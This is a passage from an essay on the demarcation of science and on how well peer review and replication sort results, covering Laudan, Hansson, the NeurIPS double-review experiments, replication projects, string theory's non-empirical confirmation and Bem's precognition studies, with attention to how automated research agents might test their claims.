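| A single scientific method | Nobody agreed on what it was, and many of its rules were too vague to apply |
| Verifiability | Nobody can fully verify a universal law, but one can say which observations would verify that the earth is flat |
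| Falsifiability | Flat-earthers pass if they name any observation that would change their minds |
| Being well tested | New scientific conjectures are untested, while carpenters have good evidence that a mitre joint is stronger than a flush joint |
| Progress | Military strategy and literary criticism have progressed, while some sciences have stagnated for decades |
| Later theories contain earlier ones | Many scientific theories do not contain their predecessors, even as special cases |

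Popper's defenders might say that being scientific is a matter of degree. Laudan replied that Popper's account of degrees can compare two theories only if one entails the other, so it cannot rank relativity above astrology. He also thought a ranking would not help much, because a claim can be easier to test without being more worthy of belief.

He admitted that he could not prove that no criterion will ever work. His fourth step generalises from the variety of existing sciences, so it shows only that a universal criterion is unlikely. He also wanted to keep asking when a claim is well confirmed and when a theory is well tested. He advised asking whether people have good evidence for a belief and dropping the words "pseudo-science" and "unscientific", which he thought expressed only emotion.

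### The Arkansas creationism case

A court had recently tried to do what Laudan considered hopeless. In *McLean v. Arkansas Bd. of Ed* (1982), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas struck down a state law that required public schools to give "creation science" balanced treatment alongside evolution. Judge William Overton listed five "essential characteristics" of science:

- Natural law guides it.
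- It explains things by reference to natural law.
- People can test it against the empirical world.
- Its conclusions are tentative.
- It is falsifiable.

He based the list partly on the testimony of the philosopher Michael Ruse, who had been more cautious. In the trial transcript from the McLean v. Arkansas Documentation Project, Ruse says there is no single definition of science, then describes some of its attributes.

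Overton concluded that creation science did not meet the criteria on the list. Laudan agreed that schools should not teach it but attacked Overton's reasoning. *Creationism on Trial*, an essay written almost twenty years later, sets out his objections. Creationists make many testable claims, and the strongest criticism of them is that they have failed their tests. People are tentative, rather than theories, and creationists had revised some of their views. The rule about natural law is also wrong if it means that scientists may not accept anything they cannot yet explain by known laws, because they often establish that something happens long before they can explain it.

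These objections show that the list is a poor definition, but not that Overton reached the wrong verdict. As *Creationism on Trial* points out, he found that the law had a religious purpose and would entangle the state with religion, and neither finding depended on what science is. The essay also argues that Overton was describing good science rather than science in general. Finding that creation science was bad science would have been enough for his purposes.

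The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas also considered how journals had treated creation science. Overton noted that no recognised scientific journal had published an article in favour of it, and that no witness had produced a paper that a journal had refused. This test gave the same result as the list for creation science, but not for the theory that comets had brought life to earth, which Chandra Wickramasinghe, a witness for the state, believed. Overton wrote that scientists in general did not accept this theory but that it had the essential characteristics of science. The list therefore identified which theories were worth discussing, and scientists still had to decide which of those were true.

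### Clusters of features and signs of pseudoscience

Pigliucci answers Laudan by rejecting the demand for necessary and sufficient conditions. Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that no definition covers all games and nothing else. Many games have a winner, but solitaire does not need one. People still use the word successfully because games overlap in many ways. Pigliucci thinks "science" works like this too, and proposes comparing fields on at least two scales, empirical support and theoretical understanding. Particle physics and evolutionary biology score high on both, while astrology and creationism score low on both. Much social science has plenty of data but incomplete theory, and string theory is theoretically sophisticated but has no new data.

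Pigliucci suggests that fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true, could make this gradual distinction precise. But the ranking of fields can depend on how their scores are combined. Suppose one field scores 0.9 for evidence and 0.2 for theory, and another scores 0.5 for each. An average puts the first field ahead, by 0.55 to 0.5. Fuzzy logic commonly uses the lower of the two scores, which puts the second ahead, by 0.5 to 0.2. Somebody has to choose between these methods, just as somebody has to weigh Kuhn's five values. Pigliucci concedes that any way of measuring the scores would be controversial. He also places the fields on his diagram by his own judgement, so the diagram shows that a gradual distinction makes sense but doesn't provide an independent test.

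Adding more features does not solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a review that collected 70 criteria from 21 published lists, and notes that nobody has a principled way to weight them. Maarten Boudry, another critic of Laudan, suggests focusing on the tricks that make an unreliable theory look reliable, such as choosing unrepresentative cases or arranging a test so that it can only confirm the theory. There are fewer of these tricks than ways for a theory to be wrong, and they are similar from field to field.

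Hansson defines pseudoscience rather than science. In his view, a claim is pseudoscientific if it meets two conditions:

- It conflicts with the most reliable knowledge about its subject that is currently available.
- It belongs to a doctrine whose main supporters try to create the impression that it represents the most reliable knowledge on that subject.

A claim's scientific status can change over time. In a 1987 article on creationism, Dolby found that the usual criteria did not clearly classify creation science, partly because it resembles respectable eighteenth-century science. Hansson replies that anyone taking a scientific view has to accept well-founded rejections of earlier views. Newton's theory of gravity was excellent science in the nineteenth century, but anyone who now claimed it was more than a very good approximation would be promoting pseudoscience.

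Hansson also defends the word "pseudoscience," which Laudan wanted to drop. If a palaeontologist mistakes a dinosaur's thigh bone for a mammal's, colleagues can probably correct the mistake by argument. A typical creationist has ready-made ways to avoid such arguments, so creationism requires a different response. In another of Hansson's examples, a biochemist who does careless experiments on many topics is merely a bad scientist, but one who keeps doing careless experiments to promote a rejected theory about a muscle protein is a pseudoscientist.

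By this definition, the 50 flukes in the pipeline's overnight run are bad science. Tests for pseudoscience would miss them, because they belong to no doctrine and the pipeline was not set up to defend a theory. Yet such errors are likely to be far more common in automated research than pseudoscientific doctrines like astrology.

Hansson's first condition also requires somebody to know which knowledge is most reliable. He gives this task to specialists in the subject, so his definition is a written rule that depends on an institution. Like Polanyi's standard of plausibility, the condition would be a poor filter for discoveries, because it counts against surprising results even when they are true.

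People nevertheless agree on most cases. Kuhn noticed that he and Popper classified much the same things as science, although their criteria differed greatly. Hansson finds the same agreement about homeopathy, astrology and Holocaust denial. This is some evidence that experts can sort claims without a stated rule. But these are extreme cases with a long public record, so they are little evidence of whether experts would agree on a new statistical result in a narrow field.

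### A test for one domain

An automated system may need only a test for the claims it produces, not a criterion for science as a whole. *Pluralism and the Problems of Demarcation* similarly replaces Laudan's single question with several that need separate answers. In an earlier edition of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Hansson held that a general definition is possible but that using it requires extra criteria for each discipline.

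For a system that studies yeast genes, the test might have five requirements:

1. The claim names the gene, the nutrient and the smallest difference in growth that would count.
2. The system states in advance how many cultures it will grow, which result would count against the claim, and what error rate it allows.
3. It lists its auxiliary assumptions and checks each one separately where possible, for example by sequencing the strain to confirm that the gene is missing.
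4. If the prediction fails, the system may change an assumption only if the change predicts the result of a new experiment, which it then performs. If it blames a second gene that does the same job, it must remove both genes and see whether growth slows.
5. After three failed changes, it rejects the claim or passes it to a biologist.

The first two requirements deal with unlimited existence claims and with probability. The other three limit how the system may respond to the Duhem-Quine problem, though they do not solve it. Writing down all five makes the test a codified rule.

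This answers part of Laudan's argument. His fourth step relies on the variety of the sciences, and claims about yeast genes vary much less than claims in cosmology and psychology. His first step also becomes easier to satisfy, because a laboratory can decide what goes into its own database and make its conditions necessary and sufficient by definition. Laudan wrote that philosophers can no longer simply decide how to use the word "science", because people already agree on many examples.

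The conditions must still identify well-supported claims, and Laudan wanted people to ask which claims are well supported instead of arguing about what science is. A test for one domain therefore follows his advice more than it refutes him. He thought philosophers lacked a general account of when a claim is well tested. Biologists may not need one if they know how experiments on yeast usually go wrong, but they would have to show that claims that pass the test hold up better than claims that fail it.

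A test of this kind also assumes that the domain's basic theory is correct. In 1859, a careful test for claims about planetary orbits would have assumed Newton's law of gravitation. It could have rejected the proposed planet Vulcan after enough failed searches, but it could not have indicated that the law was wrong. Passing such cases to a person, as the fifth requirement allows, helps only if that person is willing to question the law.

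Research agents that run on language models often have no fixed domain. The same agent might write about gene regulation and then about labour economics. Its builder would need a separate test of acceptability for each subject and a way to decide which test applies to a paper that combines them. The variety that Laudan saw in science is therefore a practical problem for such a system.

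## How well peer review and replication sort results

Journals and conferences in every field accept and reject work without agreeing on what makes it scientific. If they do this well, an automated science system may not need a separate test for each subject. Researchers have measured how well they do it by sending the same papers to two committees, planting errors in manuscripts and repeating published studies.

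### Two committees judging the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent a random tenth of its submissions through two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as programme chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second, from 2021, when the conference received more than five times as many submissions.

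| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Both rejected, or the authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Share of papers on which the committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
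| Share of rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The two committees in 2021 accepted 22.7% of the papers on average and disagreed on 23.0%. If they had each accepted 22.7% at random, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%. The actual disagreement was therefore only about a third lower than chance would produce. The 23.0% figure also counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%.

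Committee members could mark a decision as one that might go the other way, and many of the disagreements involved such decisions. If these cases count as agreement, the 2021 disagreement rate falls to 16.0%. But in 24 cases each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions. The committees agreed even less on which papers were best. One picked 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other picked 25, with only three in common. Beygelzimer and colleagues infer that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions.

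To find out where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence split each score into three parts:

score = f + b + ε.

Here f is the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, b is how generous the reviewer is in general, and ε is the reviewer's own opinion of this paper. When the model was fitted to about 6,000 scores, f had a variance of 1.28 and ε a variance of 1.27. About half of the variation that remained after correcting for harsh and generous reviewers therefore came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

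Cortes and Lawrence also counted the papers' citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05, where 1 would be perfect). Among 680 rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. However, citations are a rough proxy for quality, and accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes a correlation among them harder to detect.

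Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could easily be made to always agree by having both accept papers according to the number of references, but both would be wrong. They add that when errors are unavoidable, some variation may be useful because it keeps one type of paper from being rejected every time. A codified rule would produce consistent decisions in an experiment like theirs whether or not it was a good rule, so the NeurIPS results alone don't justify replacing reviewers with a rule.

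An older experiment suggests that peer review may be biased as well as noisy. *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes how, in 1982, the psychologists Peters and Ceci resubmitted 12 published articles to the journals that had printed them, replacing the authors' prestigious affiliations with invented low-status ones. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognised an article. Nine articles went through review again, and the journals rejected eight, mostly for "serious methodological flaws".

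If each of the nine articles had an even chance of being accepted again, as accepted papers do at NeurIPS, eight or more rejections would happen only about 2% of the time. The unknown affiliations may have counted against the articles, which would violate Merton's norm of universalism. But the journals may have been more selective than NeurIPS, and Peters and Ceci had no comparison group of articles that kept their real affiliations.

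### Errors planted in manuscripts

These experiments do not measure how many mistakes reviewers miss, because reviewers can also disagree over taste. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, measured this with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal, by inserting nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper and found, on average, between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine major errors.

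Reviewers caught the biased way of assigning patients to treatments more often than any other error. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Those who recommended rejection also found more errors overall, so the low count is unlikely to come mainly from reviewers who stopped reading once they had found a fatal flaw.

In an earlier study, 68% of reviewers failed to notice that a fictitious manuscript's results did not support its conclusions, according to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a literature review, reports that the usual detection rate in controlled trials is between a quarter and a third. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, found ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve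 reviewers' ability to detect errors.

A paper usually has several reviewers, who can catch errors that the others miss. If each of three reviewers independently has a 30% chance of noticing an error, the chance that at least one of them does is 66%. The real figure is probably lower because some errors are easier to see than others. Suppose each reviewer has a 60% chance of noticing any given error in the easier half and no chance of noticing the rest. Each reviewer still finds 30% of all errors on average, but the three together find only 47%, and no number of reviewers could find more than 50%.

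### Repeating published studies

Some errors, such as flukes in the data, can't be seen in a manuscript, and only a new study can expose them. The best-known project of this kind was published in 2015 by the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers. They repeated 100 results from psychology, each in a different laboratory, and counted a replication as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. The success rate was 36%, according to Buzbas and Devezer (2026) in *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable*. *Pandora's Box* reports that 97% of the original experiments had significant findings. Two smaller projects had higher success rates, 61% for 18 studies in experimental economics and 62% for 21 studies published in Nature and Science.

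The largest recent project in the social sciences is SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the replication part, which tested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. By the same definition of success, 49% of the papers replicated. Across the six disciplines, the rate ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but education had only 13 papers. For about one paper in ten, the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

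The replications typically had over 99% power to detect an effect as large as the original one, so small samples explain few of the failures unless the real effects are much smaller than the published ones. The real effects often do seem to be much smaller. The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Part of this drop comes from selection, because the team replicated only positive results, and studies that overestimate an effect by luck are more likely to be positive. Practical limits also shaped the sample, and the researchers completed replications for only 164 of 1,500 eligible papers.

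The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative chose 60 laboratory biology experiments from papers by Brazilian institutions and planned for three laboratories to repeat each one. Each experiment used one of three common methods: a test of cell survival, a measurement of gene activity, or a maze that tests anxiety in rodents. The laboratories carried out 143 of the 180 planned replications, and a committee that had not seen the results excluded 53 of these, often because a laboratory had departed from the protocol. That left valid replications of 45 experiments. When the team combined the replications of each experiment, nine of the 45 (20%) showed a significant effect in the original direction.

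The Brazilian replications do not show that biology is less reliable than psychology. Measurements varied more in them than in the original experiments, so many had less power than planned. Among the 35 experiments whose combined replications had enough power, the replication rate was 26%. After releasing the first version of the results, the team also found mistakes in how it had compiled the data and had to revise 26 of the replications.

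Specialists can partly predict which results will replicate. *Pandora's Box* reports that experts did this well in the earlier projects. In Brazil, researchers read a summary of each experiment and estimated its chance of success, and their estimates correlated at 0.46 with the strength of the later evidence. This supports the view that experts have useful judgement they cannot reduce to a rule. It also suggests that journals could sort results better than they do, since reviewers could make similar estimates before publication.

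### Why the rate depends on the definition

A replication can agree with the original study and still fail by a common definition, as Hullman's example of two compatible estimates showed. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions of successful replication to the SCORE results and got success rates between 28.6% and 74.8%.

An example with typical SCORE figures shows how this happens. Suppose an original study of 206 people finds a correlation of 0.25, and a replication with 545 people finds 0.10. The replication is significant at the 5% level (p ≈ 0.02), so it succeeds by the usual definition. But its 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit its data reasonably well, runs from about 0.02 to 0.18. The original 0.25 is outside this range, so the replication fails if success means finding an effect of the same size. Now suppose the replication finds only 0.05. That result is not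 significant by itself, but the overall correlation from the two studies combined is still significant.

| Definition of success | Replication finds 0.10 | Replication finds 0.05 | Share of SCORE papers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original effect is within the replication's confidence interval | Fails | Fails | 28.6% |
| The replication is significant in the original direction | Passes | Fails | 49.3% |
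| The two studies combined are significant | Passes | Passes | 74.8% |

The strictest of the three definitions tests whether the original study got the size of the effect right, which matters to a doctor deciding whether a treatment is worth its cost. It becomes harder to satisfy as the replication gets larger, because the interval narrows. The most lenient definition tests whether all the evidence together favours an effect. That evidence includes the original study, so the test is informative only if journals have not selected that study for its positive result. In the 200 papers from which the SCORE team extracted every result, about 90% of the results were significant, so such selection is a concern.

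The Brazilian replication rate also depends on how success is defined. It was 20% by statistical significance, but 42% if at least half of the laboratories had to consider the result replicated. Many laboratories counted an effect in the same direction or of comparable size as a replication, regardless of the statistical results.

Someone also has to decide what counts as repeating a study. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study that showed participants President Obama. A replication today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which feature of Obama mattered for the original claim, and the original paper may not specify it. A rule such as "accept only findings that replicate" would therefore be codified only after someone had defined success and chosen the design of the new study.

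### What a replication rate leaves open

Even with an agreed definition, a field's replication rate does not show how far to trust a single replication. Suppose that in one field 36% of findings replicate every time and the others never do, while in another field every finding replicates in 36% of attempts. A project that repeats each finding once would measure a replication rate of about 36% in both fields. In the first field, one attempt is enough to sort the findings perfectly. In the second, it does not help, because all the findings are equally replicable.

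Buzbas and Devezer prove that a set of single yes-or-no results contains no information about which of these situations is closer to the truth. They conclude that replication rates, as researchers now use them, cannot distinguish results that hold from those that do not.

Buzbas and Devezer also claim that the 100 psychology replications may be worth only nine. They use the earlier formula for correlated judges with an assumed correlation of 0.1, which gives 100/(1 + 99 × 0.1), or about nine. But the calculation applies only if all 100 attempts share one success rate, and they acknowledge that real projects do not work this way. If each study has its own independent rate, the 100 results count in full, and the usual margin of error puts the average success rate between about 27% and 45%. Their stronger point is that this average may combine very different kinds of findings.

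Repeating each study several times would help. The Brazilian team's replications of the same experiment varied considerably, so a single attempt would often have been misleading. The original results differed from the replications by even more than the replications differed from one another. Something specific to the published experiments, such as the selection of striking results, therefore explains part of the failure to replicate.

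### Whether science corrects itself afterwards

A journal can publish many wrong results without much harm if scientists later discover which ones are wrong and stop relying on them. Hull's account of scientific careers predicts that they will, since anyone who builds on a bad result suffers for it. One can test this prediction by checking whether scientists cite a paper less after a replication fails.

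In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) examined 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. They compared each paper's yearly citations after the failure with the number expected from its age and earlier citation trend. On average, the papers received 20.8 citations a year, 14% fewer than the expected 24.1, and the gap widened over time.

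Some of the remaining citations criticise the original paper. In other studies, between 3% and 12% of citations after a failed replication were critical. Assuming all of the expected 24.1 citations would have been favourable, favourable citations fell by 16% to 24%. This correction is modest, since at least three-quarters of them continued. However, papers often mention earlier work only as background, so a citation does not prove that a scientist relied on the result.

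The decline may also have other causes. Nobody chose at random which papers would fail to replicate. As Clark and colleagues point out, criticism or new methods could have reduced interest in the same papers anyway. They did not preregister their study, and in one of their alternative analyses the immediate drop disappeared, although the gradual decline remained.

Four earlier studies had found less evidence that failed replications reduce citations. Two looked at the papers from the 2015 psychology project and found no statistically significant effect. A third followed five papers and found a small fall in favourable citations and a small rise in unfavourable ones. In the fourth, which covered psychology, economics and the Nature and Science studies, papers that failed to replicate received more citations than papers that succeeded, both before and after the failure. *Pandora's Box* adds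 that this difference did not change once the failures were public. These studies had smaller samples, so they could have missed a 14% decline, but they give no reason to expect a much larger one.

Correction also depends on replication, which few people attempt. *Reproducible Research Practices and Transparency across the Biomedical Literature* examined 259 biomedical papers with empirical data. Only four (1.5%) were clearly attempts to replicate earlier work, and for eight (3.1%), a later paper reported trying to replicate at least some of the findings. Critics who want to recheck an analysis often cannot get the materials. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a 2018 attempt to check 204 papers from the journal Science. The researchers requested data and code from the authors but could reproduce the findings of only about 26% of the papers. Retractions are rarer still, at most a few per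 thousand papers.

We can combine these figures to estimate how much correction to expect. If half of 1,000 published findings would fail a replication, and scientists attempt to replicate a random 3.1% of the findings, they will expose about 15 of the 500 bad ones and miss the other 485. The 15 papers will then lose about a seventh of their citations. The figures come from different fields, so only the general scale of the estimate is meaningful.

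The best defence of the present system is that scientists do not randomly choose which findings to replicate. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* models a field in which researchers consider a finding worth replicating only if its citation rate is in the top tenth. They would have to check about 100 of 1,000 findings. Nearly 40% of psychology articles receive five or fewer citations in their first three years, so an error in one of those will mislead few people.

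Scientists do seem to concentrate on replicating prominent work, but less thoroughly than in the model. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found suitable replications for 24 (27%) of the 89 highly cited clinical studies that met its criteria, compared with 3.1% for biomedical papers in general. Prominence is also a poor guide to which findings are wrong, because citations do not predict replicability.

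The defence assumes that neglected papers stay neglected. A research agent searching the literature can retrieve an uncited paper as easily as a famous one. If it then bases hundreds of new hypotheses on that paper, an error that human scientists had no reason to check becomes important before anyone has tried to replicate the result.

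## Two cases in which institutions did not enforce empirical testing

Replication rates measure how well published tests hold up, but not whether journals and universities require a test, or what they do when a test supports something almost nobody believes. Two disputes in the 2010s raised these questions. Physicists argued over theories that had dominated parts of their field for decades although nobody could test them, and psychologists argued over a leading journal's decision to publish experiments supporting precognition, the supposed ability to sense future events.

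### Why string theory and the multiverse are hard to test

Physicists have one well-tested theory for gravity and another, the Standard Model, for the other three forces. String theory is an attempt to unite them. It describes particles as tiny vibrating loops, or strings, in a space with extra dimensions curled up too tightly for anyone to notice. One pattern of vibration matches the graviton, the hypothetical particle that carries gravity.

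The strings would be about 10 million billion times smaller than anything the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, can resolve, according to Quanta Magazine's *A Fight for the Soul of Science*. Shorter distances require proportionally higher energies, so a similar machine would need roughly 10 million billion times the LHC's energy to resolve them, and nobody knows how to build one.

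Some parts of the theory have consequences at lower energies. String theory relies on supersymmetry, which predicts an unseen partner for every known kind of particle. Ellis and Silk (2014), in *Defend the integrity of physics*, pointed out that the LHC had found no partners, but that supporters could always say the partners were too heavy for it to produce. A failed search would therefore never quite contradict supersymmetry, even though a discovery would support it.

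The multiverse is a collection of universes, or distant regions of space, where the constants of nature have different values. Some cosmologists use it to explain why the cosmological constant, which governs the accelerating expansion of the universe, is 10¹²⁰ times smaller than quantum field theory predicts. With enough universes, a few will have a small value by chance, and living things can exist only in those. We cannot observe the others because their light cannot reach us. Ellis and Silk objected that cosmologists could give this explanation whatever astronomers observed. A measurement of the curvature of space might refute one version of the multiverse, but many others would remain possible.

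Theorists could have successful careers without empirical tests of their work. Journals published the work because reviewers could check the mathematics and judge whether it solved a problem other theorists cared about. Ellis and Silk complained that such research dominated some physics departments. The Fundamental Physics Prize does not require experimental confirmation. In 2012 the investor Yuri Milner gave the first of these prizes, worth $3 million each, to nine physicists, including the string theorists Edward Witten, Juan Maldacena and Ashoke Sen.

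### The protest in Nature

Ellis and Silk wrote their article because some physicists had begun to argue openly that a sufficiently elegant and explanatory theory needs no experimental test. They wanted to ask every theorist what evidence would persuade them to abandon their theory. If no possible evidence could, they argued, the theory is not scientific. They feared that if such theories were exempt from testing, pseudoscientists would claim the same exemption, at a time when politicians and religious groups were already disputing climate science and evolution.

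They also proposed that journal editors could move speculative work into other categories, such as mathematical rather than physical cosmology, depending on how testable it might become.

Ellis and Silk showed that elegance is a poor guide to truth by listing attractive theories that turned out to be wrong, including the steady-state universe and an early attempt to unify three of the fundamental forces. But scientists know these theories are wrong because they could test them, so the examples don't show how often untestable theories are false.

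### Dawid's three arguments

One of their main targets was Richard Dawid, a physicist who had become a philosopher. In *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013), he tried to explain why string theorists trust a theory that has no experimental support. Elegance is not part of his answer. Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, calls arguments from beauty or simplicity vague and subjective, and says that using them means assuming, without evidence, that beautiful theories tend to succeed. He relies instead on three observations about the course of research:

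- **No alternatives.** Scientists have searched hard for another theory that solves the same problem and have not found one.
- **Unexpected explanations.** The theory explains things it was not designed to explain. String theory, for example, accounts for the entropy of black holes.
- **Track record.** Similar theories in the same field later passed their tests. Physicists trusted the Higgs mechanism, which gives particles their mass, long before the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012.

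Dawid thinks that all three support one intermediate claim, that very few possible theories fit the existing data. If hundreds fit, scientists would have needed luck to find the right one. Unexpected explanations support this claim less directly. Suppose a field has 20 problems. If a thousand theories are possible, a theory designed for one problem will probably solve only that one. If only two are possible and together they solve all 20, each must solve ten on average.

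The argument from missing alternatives also has a mathematical form. Let T be the statement that a theory agrees with all past and future observations, and F the statement that scientists have found no alternative to it. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that

P(T | F) > P(T).

In other words, a failed search makes the theory more probable. In simplified form, the proof assumes that:

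1. With more possible alternatives, scientists are less likely to have the right theory already and more likely to find another.
2. The failed search is relevant to the theory only because of what it reveals about the number of alternatives.
3. The difficulty of the problem is independent of that number.
4. Nobody is certain of the number beforehand.

*A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) generalises the proof so that it no longer needs the third assumption. The theorem holds even if the number of alternatives may be infinite, provided one is not certain that it is.

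But the theorem does not determine how much the probability rises. Suppose a physicist thinks there is a 20% chance that a theory has no alternatives and an 80% chance that it has many. The theory has a 90% chance of being right if it has no alternatives and a 10% chance if it has many, or 26% overall. If alternatives exist, scientists have a 90% chance of finding one when the problem is manageable, but only a 10% chance when it is too hard for them.

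| Chance that the problem is too hard, before the search | The same chance after a failed search | Chance that the theory is right after a failed search |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 57% |
| 50% | 77% | 37% |
| 90% | 97% | 29% |

The theory's probability rises in every row, as the theorem requires. But a physicist who starts with even odds that the problem is too hard mainly learns that it probably is too hard. Dawid and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, and that scientists will start with different probabilities.

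Dawid uses physicists' track record to address this problem. If they have often found the right theory in similar circumstances, they can probably find alternatives where these exist, which moves the calculation towards the top row. However, string theory is much harder than its predecessors, so past success may be a poor guide. He thinks the unexpected explanations help here, because they suggest that physicists understand the subject reasonably well. In his view, none of the three arguments is strong alone, and even together they cannot replace an experiment.

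An empiricist may reject the calculation from the start and ask where the 90% and the 10% came from. Van Basshuysen, in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, objects that the proof can convince only people who already accept confirmation without empirical evidence. According to *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023), Dawid has replied that the starting probabilities the argument needs are plausible in a successful field.

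The physicist Carlo Rovelli raises a more practical objection in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016). He argues that any theory, right or wrong, lacks alternatives under suitable assumptions. Rovelli works on loop quantum gravity, which describes gravity at the quantum scale but does not unify it with the other forces. String theory therefore has a rival as a theory of quantum gravity, but not as a theory that unifies all the forces. Ellis and Silk doubt that the forces need unifying. The theorem can't settle this, because someone has to define the problem before anyone can count the alternatives.

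### What the Munich meeting settled

In December 2015, a year after the protest, Dawid brought together about a hundred physicists and philosophers in Munich. Much of their disagreement was about the word "confirmed". To a Bayesian philosopher, evidence confirms a theory if it raises the theory's probability at all, even from 1% to 2%. Physicists usually call a theory confirmed only when it is established beyond reasonable doubt. Rovelli complained that the ambiguity helped string theorists, who could now call their theory confirmed. In a paper presented at the meeting, the string theorist Joe Polchinski had used Dawid's arguments to calculate a 94% probability that the multiverse exists.

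The historian Helge Kragh reminded the meeting of the vortex theory of atoms, which Lord Kelvin and Peter Tait developed in the nineteenth century. It described atoms as knots in the ether, a fluid that physicists wrongly believed filled space. Its admirers said its mathematics would occupy mathematicians for centuries. Dawid could answer that he does not count rich mathematics as evidence either. He argues that a world more complicated than ours might have even richer mathematics.

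The Nobel laureate David Gross praised Dawid's account of how physicists gain confidence in a theory. When the philosopher Peter Achinstein asked what he meant by confidence, Gross defined it as "I will continue to work on it." Ellis welcomed this answer, which he took to mean that Dawid's criteria can justify working on string theory but not calling it validated.

Dawid goes further in his 2017 paper. He argues that the question cannot be only where to spend research time, because the strongest reason to work on a theory is that it is probably right. Gross and Ellis had therefore agreed on a position that Dawid does not hold.

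Several philosophers in Munich also said that Bayesian reasoning had replaced falsification. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who was not there, objected in *Gathering of philosophers and physicists unaware of modern reconciliation of Bayes and Popper* that Bayesian models can and should be checked against data. His point matters for string theory because a calculation that only moves probability among known theories cannot show that all of them are wrong.

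### Untestable claims that people sensibly accept

A ban on untestable claims would exclude palaeontology as well as string theory. *Building Intuitions On Non-Empirical Arguments In Science* (2019), a post on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, compares two explanations of dinosaur fossils. Palaeontologists say that dinosaurs left them. A creationist might say that Satan buried them to deceive us, placing them exactly where palaeontologists would expect them. No fossil could show which explanation is right. Alexander argues that if this makes the Satan theory unscientific, it makes palaeontology unscientific too. People prefer the palaeontologists' explanation because it requires fewer strange things to be true.

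He makes the same point about the Great Sphinx. Most archaeologists think the pharaoh Khafre built it, while a respectable minority favour Khufu. Evidence that could decide between them may no longer exist. Archaeologists can still weigh the two possibilities, and they have to use the same kind of reasoning to dismiss the suggestion that people from Atlantis built it.

The cosmologist Sean Carroll defends the multiverse in a similar way. *Beyond Falsifiability* (2018) argues that scientists judge multiverse models as they judge any others, by how well they explain the data. It also argues that cosmologists cannot avoid considering what lies beyond the horizon, because even the assumption that the universe looks much the same there is a claim about something nobody can see.

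These arguments refute a rule that every accepted claim must be testable against every rival, but they are a weaker defence of string theory. Palaeontologists have made many predictions about where fossils will turn up that could have been wrong, and the Satan theory succeeds only by copying them. String theory has no such record of predictions. The mathematician Peter Woit notes in Nautilus' *Is it time to embrace unverified theories* that a theory can fail by predicting something wrong or by predicting nothing, and he thinks string theory has failed in the second way.

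Alexander also imagines a theory that explains the masses of a hundred particles by matching them to the measurements of a sphere, and says it would be compelling even if it predicted nothing new. A reader of the post gave a real example, the Koide formula. The masses of the electron and its two heavier relatives, the muon and the tau, add up to 2/3 of the square of the sum of their square roots, to within one part in 100,000. Physicists still disagree about whether this means anything. Three masses are much weaker evidence than a hundred, but the case shows how hard it is to judge a neat pattern without a further test. Alexander leaves open whether arguments from simplicity are reliable enough to guide physics.

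### Bem's experiments on precognition

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published *Feeling the Future* in the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology, a leading journal in his field. He reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total, and eight of the nine gave statistically significant evidence for precognition.

In the first experiment, participants saw two curtains on a computer screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the correct side at random only after the guess, so participants should have been right half the time. When the picture was erotic, they were right 53.07% of the time.

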